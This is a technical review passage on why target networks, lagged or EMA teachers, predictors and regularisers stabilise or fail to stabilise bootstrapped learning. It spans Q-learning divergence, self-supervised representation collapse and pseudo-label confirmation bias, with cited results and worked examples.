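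| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Adding the target network to replay raised the score in all five games. It increased the Breakout score by about a third and multiplied the Seaquest score by about three and a half. But replay alone did better than the target network alone in four of the games. The scores don't show whether the weaker agents' values had diverged or the agents had just learned less.

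According to *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using one network for both predictions and targets is dangerous because each update changes them in a correlated way. A separate target network removes that immediate link, but the link returns when the trained network's weights are next copied into it.

### How often the deadly triad causes divergence

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the instability directly by training variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, repeating each run three times. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted any run whose estimates exceeded that limit as a soft divergence.

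No run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61 per cent of runs with ordinary Q-learning, which used no target network. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra number.

Upward bias in the targets also affected these rates. Q-learning builds its targets from the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using one network to choose the next action and another to supply its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of runs diverged softly when the lagged network supplied the value, compared with 33 per cent when the current network did. Both versions reduce the bias, so this comparison is good evidence that the lag itself helps.

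Bootstrapping and off-policy data also affected stability. Targets that include more real rewards before using an estimate rely less on bootstrapping. With ordinary Q-learning, the rate of soft divergence was 94 per cent with one real reward and 21 per cent with ten. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent. It also raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2 to 23 per cent, so a lagged teacher did not remove the effect of off-policy data.

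Under ordinary Q-learning, larger networks were less stable than small ones, with soft divergence in 67 per cent of runs compared with 53 per cent, but they played better. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they can treat states more independently. In some runs with values around 1,000, the agent also played reasonably well, probably because it still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

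### When theory guarantees convergence

Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, analyse three kinds of lagged target: a running average of the student, a periodic copy, and a pair of networks that supply each other's targets. The models are linear in their weights, learn from on-policy data, and estimate the value of a fixed policy. All three methods approach the same solution as ordinary value learning. But ordinary value learning already converges under these conditions, so the result does not explain how a target network could stabilise an unstable training loop.

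Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove convergence for linear models with off-policy data, including a form of Q-learning in which the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Their proof combines three measures:

1. The teacher moves more and more slowly relative to the student, so the student's task approaches ordinary regression on fixed targets.
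2. A ridge penalty, which pulls the student's weights towards zero, keeps the best fit from moving as far as the teacher does. This brings the loop gain below one.
3. Two limits on the size of the weights keep the teacher's movement under control.

The ridge penalty also changes the solution. In the two-state example, a penalty of strength c reduces the gain of a full fit from 1.8 to 1.8/(1 + c), so the loop settles if c is above 0.8. This leaves the solution correct there, because the penalty pulls the weight toward zero and the correct weight is zero. But if the correct weight is 1, which requires a reward of −0.8 on the trained transition, any penalty strong enough to stabilise the loop gives the weight the wrong sign. With c = 1, for example, the weight settles at −4.

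Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires training data from every state and action. For evaluating a fixed way of acting, the theorem also gives a bound on the error. In another two-state problem, from earlier research, the penalty makes the answer more accurate. Without the penalty, the error becomes arbitrarily large when about 71 per cent of the data come from one state. A penalty of 0.02 is enough to prevent this, but 0.01 is too weak.

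Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on Baird's counterexample, a well-known problem from 1995 in which ordinary off-policy learning diverges even though the model can represent the correct values. The versions with a target network converged even without a ridge penalty, while the standard methods diverged even with a mild one. They leave open when a target network is enough by itself, though the two-state example proves that it is not always enough.

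### Why a longer interval can rescue one loop but not another

*Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) explains the difference using Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives. H describes how strongly a change in the student's weights pulls the student back towards a fixed target. J describes how much a change in the teacher's weights changes the student's update. Copying the student's weights into the teacher at every step is stable, for small enough steps, if J − H has only negative eigenvalues, so that deviations die away. Fitting each target fully before the next copy is stable if H⁻¹J, the matrix version of the loop gain, always shrinks the error.

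With one weight, these conditions agree. In the two-state example, H = 1 and J = 1.8, so J − H is 0.8 and H⁻¹J is 1.8, and both conditions fail. With several weights, the first condition can fail while the second holds, as in the earlier two-number refresh model. For neural networks, whose derivatives vary with the weights, Fellows and colleagues average the matrices along the line between the current weights and the solution.

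They give a refresh interval that guarantees stability. Let F be the largest factor by which a full fit can multiply the error, D the corresponding factor for one step with a fresh copy, eta the step size and h the smallest curvature of the student's loss. If F is below one and eta is small enough, the loop is stable for any interval k with

k > 1 + [log(1 − F) − log(D + F)] / log(1 − eta × h).

For F = 0.85, D = 1.5, eta = 0.1 and h = 1, this requires at least 28 steps. If h is 0.1, the slowest direction learns ten times more slowly, and this requires at least 275 steps. These intervals are sufficient but may be longer than necessary. With a fixed step size, sampling noise still keeps the weights from settling exactly.

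Experiments on Baird's counterexample fit this account. With a step size of 0.01 and gamma = 0.99, Fellows and colleagues found that training diverged when they refreshed the teacher every 1, 5 or 10 steps, though more slowly at the longer of these intervals. It converged at intervals of 500 steps or more.

The benefit disappears if the step size shrinks to zero while the refresh interval stays fixed. The student eventually moves so little between copies that the k small steps it takes in that interval have almost the same effect as one ordinary step k times as large. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making the teacher slow down faster than the student.

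Fellows and colleagues also propose a penalty that is zero whenever the student and teacher agree and, unlike ridge regularisation, does not move the final solution. They prove that some setting of this penalty always makes the full-fit condition hold, and conclude that tuning the step size and refresh interval can then stabilise any problem. The two-state example contradicts that conclusion. There, the only penalty settings that satisfy the full-fit condition make the student diverge from its fixed target, so it never reaches the full fit. With any other setting, the student starts each interval at the teacher's weight, where the penalty is zero, and ends it further from the correct answer.

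Giving the model more weights can help where a penalty of this kind cannot. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies linear models with more weights than they need to fit the data. It proves that combining such a model with a target network relaxes the condition for convergence in certain cases, though neither does so alone. Training on complete trajectories satisfies the relaxed condition.

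The two-state example suggests why. Suppose training uses both transitions equally often and fits the targets as closely as the model can before each refresh. With one weight, the best compromise between the two targets multiplies w by 1.08 at each refresh. With a second weight, the model can match both targets exactly, so each new value is 0.9 times the teacher's value for the second state, as it would be if the values were stored in a table. Complete trajectories matter because they also train the states whose values appear in the targets. In the Atari results, larger networks were less stable under ordinary Q-learning, but those runs had no target network, so they don't conflict with this explanation.

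### Learning without a lagged target

If a target network works by limiting how much the student changes, a direct penalty on that change might replace it. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) computes targets with the current network and adds a penalty that keeps its outputs close to those of an older copy. New information can then enter the targets immediately, and the strength of the penalty can be set separately from the age of the values in the target. The paper reports better performance from fewer samples than with target networks.

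*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici et al., 2024) introduces PQN, a method that uses neither a target network nor a replay buffer. PQN normalises the signals inside the network and collects experience from many copies of the environment at once. Gallici and colleagues report training up to 50 times faster than DQN, though much of that gain comes from running the environments in parallel.

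The two-state example roughly shows how normalisation can help. The second value is 2w because that state's input is twice as large as the first's. If the model rescales both inputs to the same size, both values become w, the target becomes 0.9w, and the gain falls below one without any lag. The model can then no longer tell the two states apart. This does no harm here because both values should be zero, and a real network has many features that can distinguish states whose inputs have the same overall size.

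*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) keeps two networks but replaces periodic copying with gradient steps that move the target network toward the student. This is another way to update the teacher, and it still leaves open how fast the teacher should follow the student.

### What the lag costs

A lagged teacher slows learning about distant rewards. Suppose an agent stores each state's value separately and receives its only reward on the twentieth move. During the first interval, the reward can affect only the value of the state just before it. Each refresh lets the information move back one more state, so it takes 19 refreshes to reach the start. DQN refreshes its target every 10,000 updates, so this would take 190,000 updates. If each target included the next ten real rewards, one refresh would be enough.

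Lee gives an exact worst-case rate for the simplest version of this problem, in which a table stores the values and every entry updates at every step without noise. With refresh interval m, each refresh multiplies the error by gamma + (1 − gamma) × (1 − eta)^m. For gamma = 0.9 and eta = 0.1:

| Steps between refreshes | Error factor per refresh | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 69 |
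| 10 | 0.935 | 103 |
| 50 | 0.901 | 331 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 658 |

Longer intervals between refreshes achieve more per refresh but less per training step. This loop is stable even without the lag, so the lag slows training with no benefit.

Noise changes that calculation even when the values are stored in a table. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, tested several intervals between target updates on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short intervals, learning sometimes failed completely. With medium intervals, it could be fast at first but then stopped improving, and with long intervals it was slow but succeeded. In the grid world, updating the target at every step failed because a large constant learning rate made the early value estimates much too high.

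Their analysis explains why the best interval between target refreshes changes during training. After each refresh, the expected error is at most gamma times the old error plus the error from fitting the new targets imperfectly. Early on, the first term is large, so a rough fit is good enough and frequent refreshes save time. Later, the fitting error dominates, so the student needs more time between refreshes to average out the noise in its targets.

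Weissmann and colleagues prove that their best fixed schedule for refreshing the target network needs more samples than a schedule whose intervals grow by a factor of gamma^(−2/3) at each refresh. The gap grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. For gamma = 0.99, the interval grows by about 0.7 per cent per refresh and doubles after roughly 103 refreshes. In their experiments, lengthening the intervals made training much steadier when the first interval was short and did no harm when it was long. The proof covers only values stored in a table, and the Lunar Lander experiment trained its network with plain gradient descent instead of the more common Adam optimiser.

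The Atari study by van Hasselt and colleagues also includes a case where the lag was unnecessary. Of the 336 combinations, the one with the best median score after 20 million frames used ordinary Q-learning without a target network. It had a large network, ten real rewards in each target and uniform replay. These runs were too short to reach the best scores known at the time, so they favoured methods that learn quickly.

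## Why do networks that predict their own outputs not collapse to a constant?

Every Q-learning target contains a reward from outside the network. Several methods for learning from unlabelled images have no such signal. They train a network to predict its own output, or a lagged copy's output, for a second version of the same image. A network could do this perfectly by collapsing to the same output for every image, which would make it useless, yet these methods learn good representations. Later experiments showed that the lagged copy, which at first seemed to prevent collapse, is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it.

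### A perfect score for a useless network

These methods make two views of each image, such as two random crops with altered colours. An encoder network turns each view into a list of numbers, called its representation. The student's output for one view has to match the teacher's output for the other. To do this without collapsing, the student has to use what the views share, such as the animal in the photograph, and ignore what differs, such as the lighting.

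In complete collapse, the student and teacher both give the same output, such as (1, 0), for every image. The gap is then zero for every pair, so no update can reduce the loss, but the representation contains no information about the image. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, the outputs still vary but leave many of the available directions unused. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR rule out a constant output by also pushing the representations of different images apart.

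The loss can be low whether training succeeds or collapses, so researchers freeze the trained encoder and test whether its representations support classification. They usually test it on sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, where random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. They either train a linear classifier on the representations or label each test image according to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

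### Removing one part at a time

Grill and colleagues developed their 2020 method, BYOL, from an experiment with a frozen teacher whose weights were random. The teacher scored only 1.4 per cent, but a student trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8 per cent. This suggested that a better teacher might produce a better student, so they replaced the frozen teacher with an EMA of the student. They also gave the student a small extra network, the predictor, which is trained to predict the teacher's representation of one view from the student's representation of the other.

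| BYOL's teacher | Starting alpha | Starting lag in steps | Accuracy after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0 | – | 18.8% |
| EMA | 0.001 | 999 | 69.8% |
| EMA | 0.01 | 99 | 72.5% |
| EMA | 0.1 | 9 | 68.4% |
| Copied every step | 1 | 0 | 0.3% |

Avoiding collapse seems to depend more on the predictor than on the lag, although the table suggests that even a short lag prevents it. When Grill and colleagues removed the lag and raised the predictor's learning rate, accuracy reached 66.5 per cent. When they kept the EMA teacher, which provides the lag, but removed the predictor, accuracy was 0.2 per cent.

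Chen and He reached a similar conclusion with SimSiam, which uses the current student as the teacher at every step. Its accuracy was 67.7 per cent after 100 epochs. Without stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and accuracy was 0.1 per cent. Accuracy was also 0.1 per cent without the predictor. Each view takes a turn as the target, so without a predictor, stop-gradient only halves the gradient and can't change where training ends. Removing the normalisation layers from the predictor and the layers just before it lowered accuracy to 34.6 per cent but didn't cause collapse, so normalisation in those layers isn't needed to prevent it.

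Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which has no predictor. Its student and teacher each assign a view a probability distribution over a large set of categories that have no meaning in advance. They compared four teachers by nearest-neighbour accuracy:

| DINO's teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Current student | 0.1% |
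| Student from the previous step | 0.1% |
| Student from the previous epoch | 66.6% |
| EMA of the student | 72.8% |

The previous-epoch teacher is refreshed once per epoch, a long interval of about 1,250 steps at DINO's usual batch size. DINO needed a lagging teacher, but lag alone did not prevent collapse. DINO also subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which prevents one category from dominating, and sharpens them, which prevents all categories from becoming equally likely. If either operation is missing, student and teacher converge on the same distribution for every image. SwAV, which spreads each batch evenly over the categories, scored 64.7 per cent in the same comparison with no lag.

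An EMA can also improve the targets. DINO's EMA teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, which Caron and colleagues attribute to averaging many past students. The previous-epoch teacher had no such advantage. Grill and colleagues found that an EMA teacher raised the accuracy of SimCLR, which already has protection against collapse, from 69.4 to 70.7 per cent.

### Why the collapsed point can repel

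*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) explains the predictor's role using linear networks. In the simplest case, each image is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise, here with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The student therefore predicts p × w × (first view), and the target is w × (second view). Collapse means w = 0.

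If the loss is half the average squared gap, it equals

½ × w² × [(1 − p)² + 0.25 × (1 + p²)].

The bracket is always positive, so an optimiser that can change both prediction and target will shrink w, whatever the value of p. Stop-gradient removes the pull on the target. When the teacher is the current student, the weights then change at these rates:

rate of change of w = p × (1 − 1.25p) × w

rate of change of p = (1 − 1.25p) × w²

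At p = 0.5, w grows at 19 per cent per unit of time. Without stop-gradient, it would shrink at 56 per cent. Without a predictor, p is fixed at 1 and w shrinks at 25 per cent, even with stop-gradient.

Because the views are noisy, the best prediction of the second view is 0.8 times the first. When p is below 0.8, the prediction is too small, so training raises both p and w. But a larger w also raises the next target, so the prediction remains too small until p reaches 0.8. For a fixed p, the loop gain is 0.8/p. At p = 0.5 the gain is 1.6, so a small w grows, and this growth prevents collapse here. Without a predictor, the gain is 0.8 and w decays to zero. An EMA teacher can slow that decay but not reverse it, which is consistent with BYOL's failure when it has an EMA teacher but no predictor.

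Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, changes the result. If the predictor and encoder learn at the same speed, the decay eventually makes w² equal to p². From then on, p changes at the rate p² × (1 − 1.25p) − eta × p, where eta is the strength of the decay.

| Weight decay | Collapses if p starts below | Otherwise p settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
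| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | Always collapses | – |

Without decay, any positive p moves away from collapse. But near zero, p² is much smaller than p, so even weak decay makes a network collapse if it starts close enough to zero. Moderate decay still helps in practice because it reduces the influence of the starting weights. On STL-10, a smaller image dataset, Tian and colleagues measured 74.5 per cent accuracy with weight decay and 70.6 per cent without.

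The model also gives a reason for the predictor to learn fast, but not too fast. Without weight decay, the encoder is certain to avoid collapse if w² starts above p² divided by the predictor's relative learning speed. A faster predictor makes this condition easier to meet, but it also makes the encoder grow less. If p rises from near zero to 0.8, w² grows by 0.64 when the encoder and predictor learn at the same speed, and by only 0.064 when the predictor is ten times faster.

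Grill and colleagues suggested that the EMA teacher works mainly by keeping the predictor close to optimal. Tian and colleagues tested this by replacing the predictor with the best linear fit at every step. Accuracy on STL-10 was about 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 75 per cent for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. Grill and colleagues made a similar replacement without an EMA teacher and got 52.5 per cent on ImageNet. An optimal predictor may therefore be enough to avoid collapse, but it does not ensure a good representation.

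### What the moving average contributes

BYOL failed when its teacher was an instant copy of the student, despite having a predictor and stop-gradient. Real representations have many directions, and the equations in Tian and colleagues' model apply separately to each one only if the predictor and encoder align on the same directions. Growth that is too fast early in training can prevent this alignment. An EMA teacher trails a growing student, so if the teacher's weights are half as large as the student's, the predictor's immediate goal is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The goal rises as the teacher catches up. In the theory, a faster predictor also makes alignment easier, which may explain why using one could replace BYOL's EMA.

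The experiments support this account for one kind of predictor. On STL-10, a linear predictor restricted to a symmetric matrix scored 75.1 per cent with an EMA teacher and 36.6 per cent without one. The EMA made little difference for an unrestricted linear predictor, which scored 74.5 per cent with it and 72.9 per cent without it.

A slow teacher can also make collapse more likely. With a weight decay of 0.1, a direction collapses if its p starts below a threshold, which is 0.12 when the teacher equals the student and 0.17 when the teacher's weights are 0.8 times the student's. Some directions may therefore collapse while others do not, which is called dimensional collapse.

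Tian and colleagues then used the theory to calculate a linear predictor from the student's representations instead of training one. On ImageNet, this scored 72.4 per cent after 300 epochs, compared with 69.9 for a trained linear predictor and 72.5 for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. This is good evidence that the theory applies at least partly to real networks, although it assumes linear networks, data that vary equally in every direction and a symmetric predictor.

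A second explanation concerns the average representation over all images, which is large when outputs are nearly constant. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) finds that SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient together produce a gradient that reduces this average. In a mirrored version of SimSiam, which collapses, the corresponding gradient increases it. DINO's centring subtracts a similar average directly, and *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports that the average grows rapidly without centring. These findings are compatible with Tian and colleagues' analysis, which describes how the useful directions grow.

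### Slow teachers that still fail

Recent work in other fields confirms that a slowly changing teacher does not always prevent collapse. *CAPE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a scene changes after an action. When an EMA teacher replaced the contrastive loss, the representation collapsed quickly. The suspected cause is that the predictor learned to ignore the action and produce a nearly static output, which is easy to match when the teacher changes slowly. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a study of brain recordings, penalizes outputs that vary too little, because earlier work had found that an EMA teacher did not reliably prevent constant outputs.

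Other parts of the loss can do some of what the teacher does. *TIPSv2* (2026) trains on images and captions with a contrastive loss that already protects the encoder from collapse. Using an EMA of only the final layers retained most of the performance of a full EMA teacher, but removing the EMA entirely made training severely unstable. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) also trains on images and text, but it has no contrastive loss and adapts the combination of predictor and stop-gradient.

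Sometimes a run with a slow teacher learns well at first and then declines. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) hides parts of an image and trains the student to predict the teacher's representation of them. When the targets came only from the teacher's last layer, longer training reduced accuracy:

| Epochs of training | Last layer only | Four layers |
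|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| 200 | 59.3% | 65.5% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| 600 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

When the targets came from the last layer, increasing the teacher's lag from about 80 steps to about 2,500 raised accuracy from 42.1 to 62.2 per cent. With targets from four layers, accuracy varied by less than 1.3 points over the same range of lags. This may be because early layers stay closer to the image and so provide steadier targets.

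### Losing local detail in long training runs

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a similar decline in a vision model with 6.7 billion weights. The model learns a representation of the whole image and one for each small square patch. Over a million training steps, its ImageNet accuracy kept improving, but its performance at segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, fell after about 200,000 steps. The representations of patches showing unrelated things had become too similar. The model had not collapsed in the usual sense, and testing only whole-image classification would not have revealed the problem.

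The remedy is Gram anchoring, an extra loss that pulls the student's Gram matrix towards that of an earlier checkpoint. A Gram matrix lists the similarity between every pair of patches in an image. Rotating all the patch representations together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the representations can keep changing as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

| Anchor | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation score |
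|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 |
| Step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 |
| Step 200,000, images at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 |
| Step 100,000, images at double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 |

The developers added the loss only after a million steps, and much of the lost detail returned within the next 10,000. A checkpoint from step 1,000,000 made a worse anchor because its patch similarities had already degraded. The full procedure replaces the anchor with the current EMA teacher every 10,000 steps, so the method does not depend on one permanently frozen reference. Replacing the anchor may be safe because the student has by then recovered the better similarities.

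When the finished model served as a fixed teacher for smaller students, the problem did not appear, even over a million steps, so the developers left out the anchor. This suggests that the moving teacher was a cause, though the students were also far smaller. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, keeps its anchor frozen at a checkpoint from before the decline. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that the effects of anchoring depend on model size and the choice of checkpoint. In a smaller model, an anchor from a DINO checkpoint mainly improved the matching of corresponding patches across views, while in a larger one it helped the deeper layers retain the patches' appearance.

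### Freezing a teacher that has learned something

BYOL's frozen teacher was poor because its weights were random. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a teacher to reconstruct hidden parts of a video from the visible parts, then freezes it. The student learns to predict the teacher's representations of the hidden parts. A constant output can't succeed at either stage because the targets, first pixels and then the frozen teacher's representations, vary from video to video.

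This method, called SALT, scored higher on two tests than V-JEPA 2, which uses an EMA teacher, when both were trained on the same 3.6 million videos. On Something-Something v2, which tests recognition of movements, the 300-million-weight SALT model scored 74.9 per cent and its V-JEPA 2 counterpart 68.2 per cent. On Kinetics-400, which depends more on appearance, the scores were 85.4 and 83.8 per cent. SALT also used less computation in total, including the computation used to train the teacher.

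A weaker teacher could produce the best student. The best split of 240,000 training steps gave the teacher only 40,000, and a 300-million-weight teacher produced better students than larger teachers did, even when the student had 2 billion weights. Fixing the target also made the student's loss a useful guide to its accuracy. The loss explained about 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy between checkpoints from one run. Li and colleagues can't yet explain what makes a good teacher. Performance also levelled off as the student grew, and they suspect this was because the data was limited.

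### Constraining the representation directly

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) removes the teacher and passes all views through one network, with no EMA, stop-gradient or separate target. One part of the loss pulls the representations of an image's views together. The other part, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto random directions and penalises any difference between the projected values and a standard bell curve. Identical outputs would project to a single point in each direction and receive a large penalty.

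With no moving target, training minimises one fixed loss. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution when the later task is unknown. They also report 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and stable training for a model with 1.8 billion weights.

The SIGReg constraint is weaker in practice than in theory. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 representations that used only 48 of their 64 dimensions, then adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted all of these batches as Gaussian, along with 90 per cent of batches that used only 32 dimensions. Testing more random directions did not help, because the batches were too small. With 48 dimensions in use, the spread varies between directions with a variance of about 0.010, and sampling noise in a batch of 256 adds about 0.008. A batch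 of 1,024 reduces that noise to 0.002, and at that size the test detected the missing dimensions.

Das and Chaudhari also dispute that a full Gaussian is the right aim. A Gaussian requires a representation's length to be independent of its direction, whereas pulling views together favours shorter representations for ambiguous images. Their replacement, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg scored 78.9 per cent and PolarReg's basic version scored 81.0. Adding a penalty to make length and direction independent reduced PolarReg's score to 80.0. On the full dataset, PolarReg matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and finished 1.8 points higher.

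Where the constraint acts also matters. LeJEPA applies SIGReg to the outputs of a small extra network that users discard after training. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that the encoder's own outputs for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Applying SIGReg to those outputs as well reduced the average to 0.01.

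*When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) reports that, on time series, LeJEPA often collapsed with the study's standard ways of creating views, while DINO remained stable. To include LeJEPA in the comparison, the researchers had to design a different pair of views for it, one smoothed and one with added noise.

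## How do wrong labels feed on themselves in self-training?

In self-training, a model predicts labels for unlabelled data and then trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. When a pseudo-label is wrong, training on it reinforces the mistake, so the model tends to repeat it with more confidence in the next set of labels.

### A vote that moves away from the middle

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. It answers three times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The label is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is the probability that all three answers are right, p³, plus the probability that exactly two are, 3p²(1 − p). If the model learns to match the vote exactly, this becomes its new value of p.

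| Round | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The procedure is the same in both columns. At the balance point, p = 0.5, the loop gain is 1.5, so a small lead for either answer grows by half each round. The gain falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the loop settles firmly at whichever end it reaches.

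Taking more votes makes the wrong column worse. With nine votes, the gain at the balance point is 2.46, and a model that starts at 0.40 drops to 0.27 in one round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the paper proves that the chance of missing the most likely answer with m votes is at most exp(−2m(p − 0.5)²), which soon becomes negligible as m grows. More votes don't help when the most likely answer is wrong, and the model's own answers generally can't reveal the error, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a right one.

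Adding some correct labels from outside the loop can change the result. If a fraction c of the targets are true labels, the new p is (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³) + c. With c = 0.05, the balance point moves down to 0.44, so a model that starts at 0.40 still gets worse and ends at 0.06. If c is above one ninth, the balance point disappears and the model reaches the right answer from any starting point.

### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

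Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the damage from wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They gave a network a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images and had it label the rest, replacing these pseudo-labels after every epoch. With 500 true labels, the error rate was 52 per cent. Training on the labelled images alone gave about 44 per cent in a slightly different set-up, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good. The network's confidence in its wrong predictions also increased greatly during training.

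One tested remedy, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, which discourages overconfident predictions. Another put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would have included about one.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
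| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The extra labelled images mattered most when true labels were scarce. Using 64 per batch with mixup gave an error of 19.4 per cent, which was worse than using 16. How well the combination worked also depended on the network. With a different design, the error was 29.5 per cent until Arazo and colleagues added further regularisation.

Tarvainen and Valpola's Mean Teacher tries to improve the targets by taking them from a teacher whose weights are an EMA of the student's. They tested it on photographs of house numbers, with labels for 250 of the 73,257 images. The error was 4.35 per cent, compared with 9.69 per cent when the current student supplied the targets and 27.77 per cent without unlabelled images. When every image had a true label, the EMA teacher made no difference. They kept the lag short early in training, so that the student's poor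 early weights would quickly lose influence on the teacher, and lengthened it later.

*Dual Student* (2019) argues that an EMA teacher becomes tied to its student. In its experiments, the distance between their weights approached zero as training went on. The teacher still lags by the same number of steps, but once the student's weights have nearly stopped changing, they are almost identical to their recent average. The teacher then repeats any mistake that the student has settled on. The paper instead trains two students with separate weights that guide each other. This can correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but probably not one that both have learned.

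### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Another approach is to reject doubtful labels. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses a pseudo-label only if the model gives one class a probability of at least 0.95. The model labels a lightly altered copy of the image, then learns to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy. With 250 true labels on CIFAR-10, its error was 5.07 per cent, compared with 32.32 for Mean Teacher and 49.78 for ordinary pseudo-labels in the same codebase. With four labels per class, the better version of FixMatch had an error of 11.39 per cent.

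Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more pass as the model becomes confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this creates a natural curriculum. It can also slow early learning, according to *Transferable Candidate Proposal with Bounded Uncertainty* (2023). The paper describes later methods, such as FreeMatch, that adjust the threshold during training, both overall and for each class.

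A confidence threshold lowers the share of wrong labels only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images and gets 800 right. If 70 per cent of the right labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones pass the threshold, the model trains on 560 right labels and 40 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels falls from 20 to 7 per cent. If the model is equally confident in both, so that 70 per cent of each pass, it trains on 560 right labels and 140 wrong ones. The threshold has then discarded 300 images, but the share of wrong labels is still 20 per cent.

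Self-training can turn the first case into the second. Once a wrong label passes the confidence threshold, training pushes the model's confidence in it towards 100 per cent, so it will probably pass again. Arazo and colleagues measured rising certainty in wrong predictions, which would have this effect. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would only delay it.

### Models that keep adapting after deployment

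A deployed classifier may encounter conditions that were missing from its training data, such as fog or a faulty camera. In test-time adaptation, it keeps training on the unlabelled images it receives. This often helps at first, but there are no true labels to correct its mistakes, and the stream of images may never end.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) tests long-term stability by taking a model through the same series of conditions 20 times. In its analysis of a simple two-class classifier, wrong pseudo-labels move examples from one class to the other until the model stops predicting the first class. The paper's remedy, PeTTA, monitors how far the model has drifted from its original state. As the drift grows, PeTTA slows the updates and pulls the model back more strongly. With PeTTA, the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 24.3 per cent on the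 first pass and 23.0 per cent on the twentieth.

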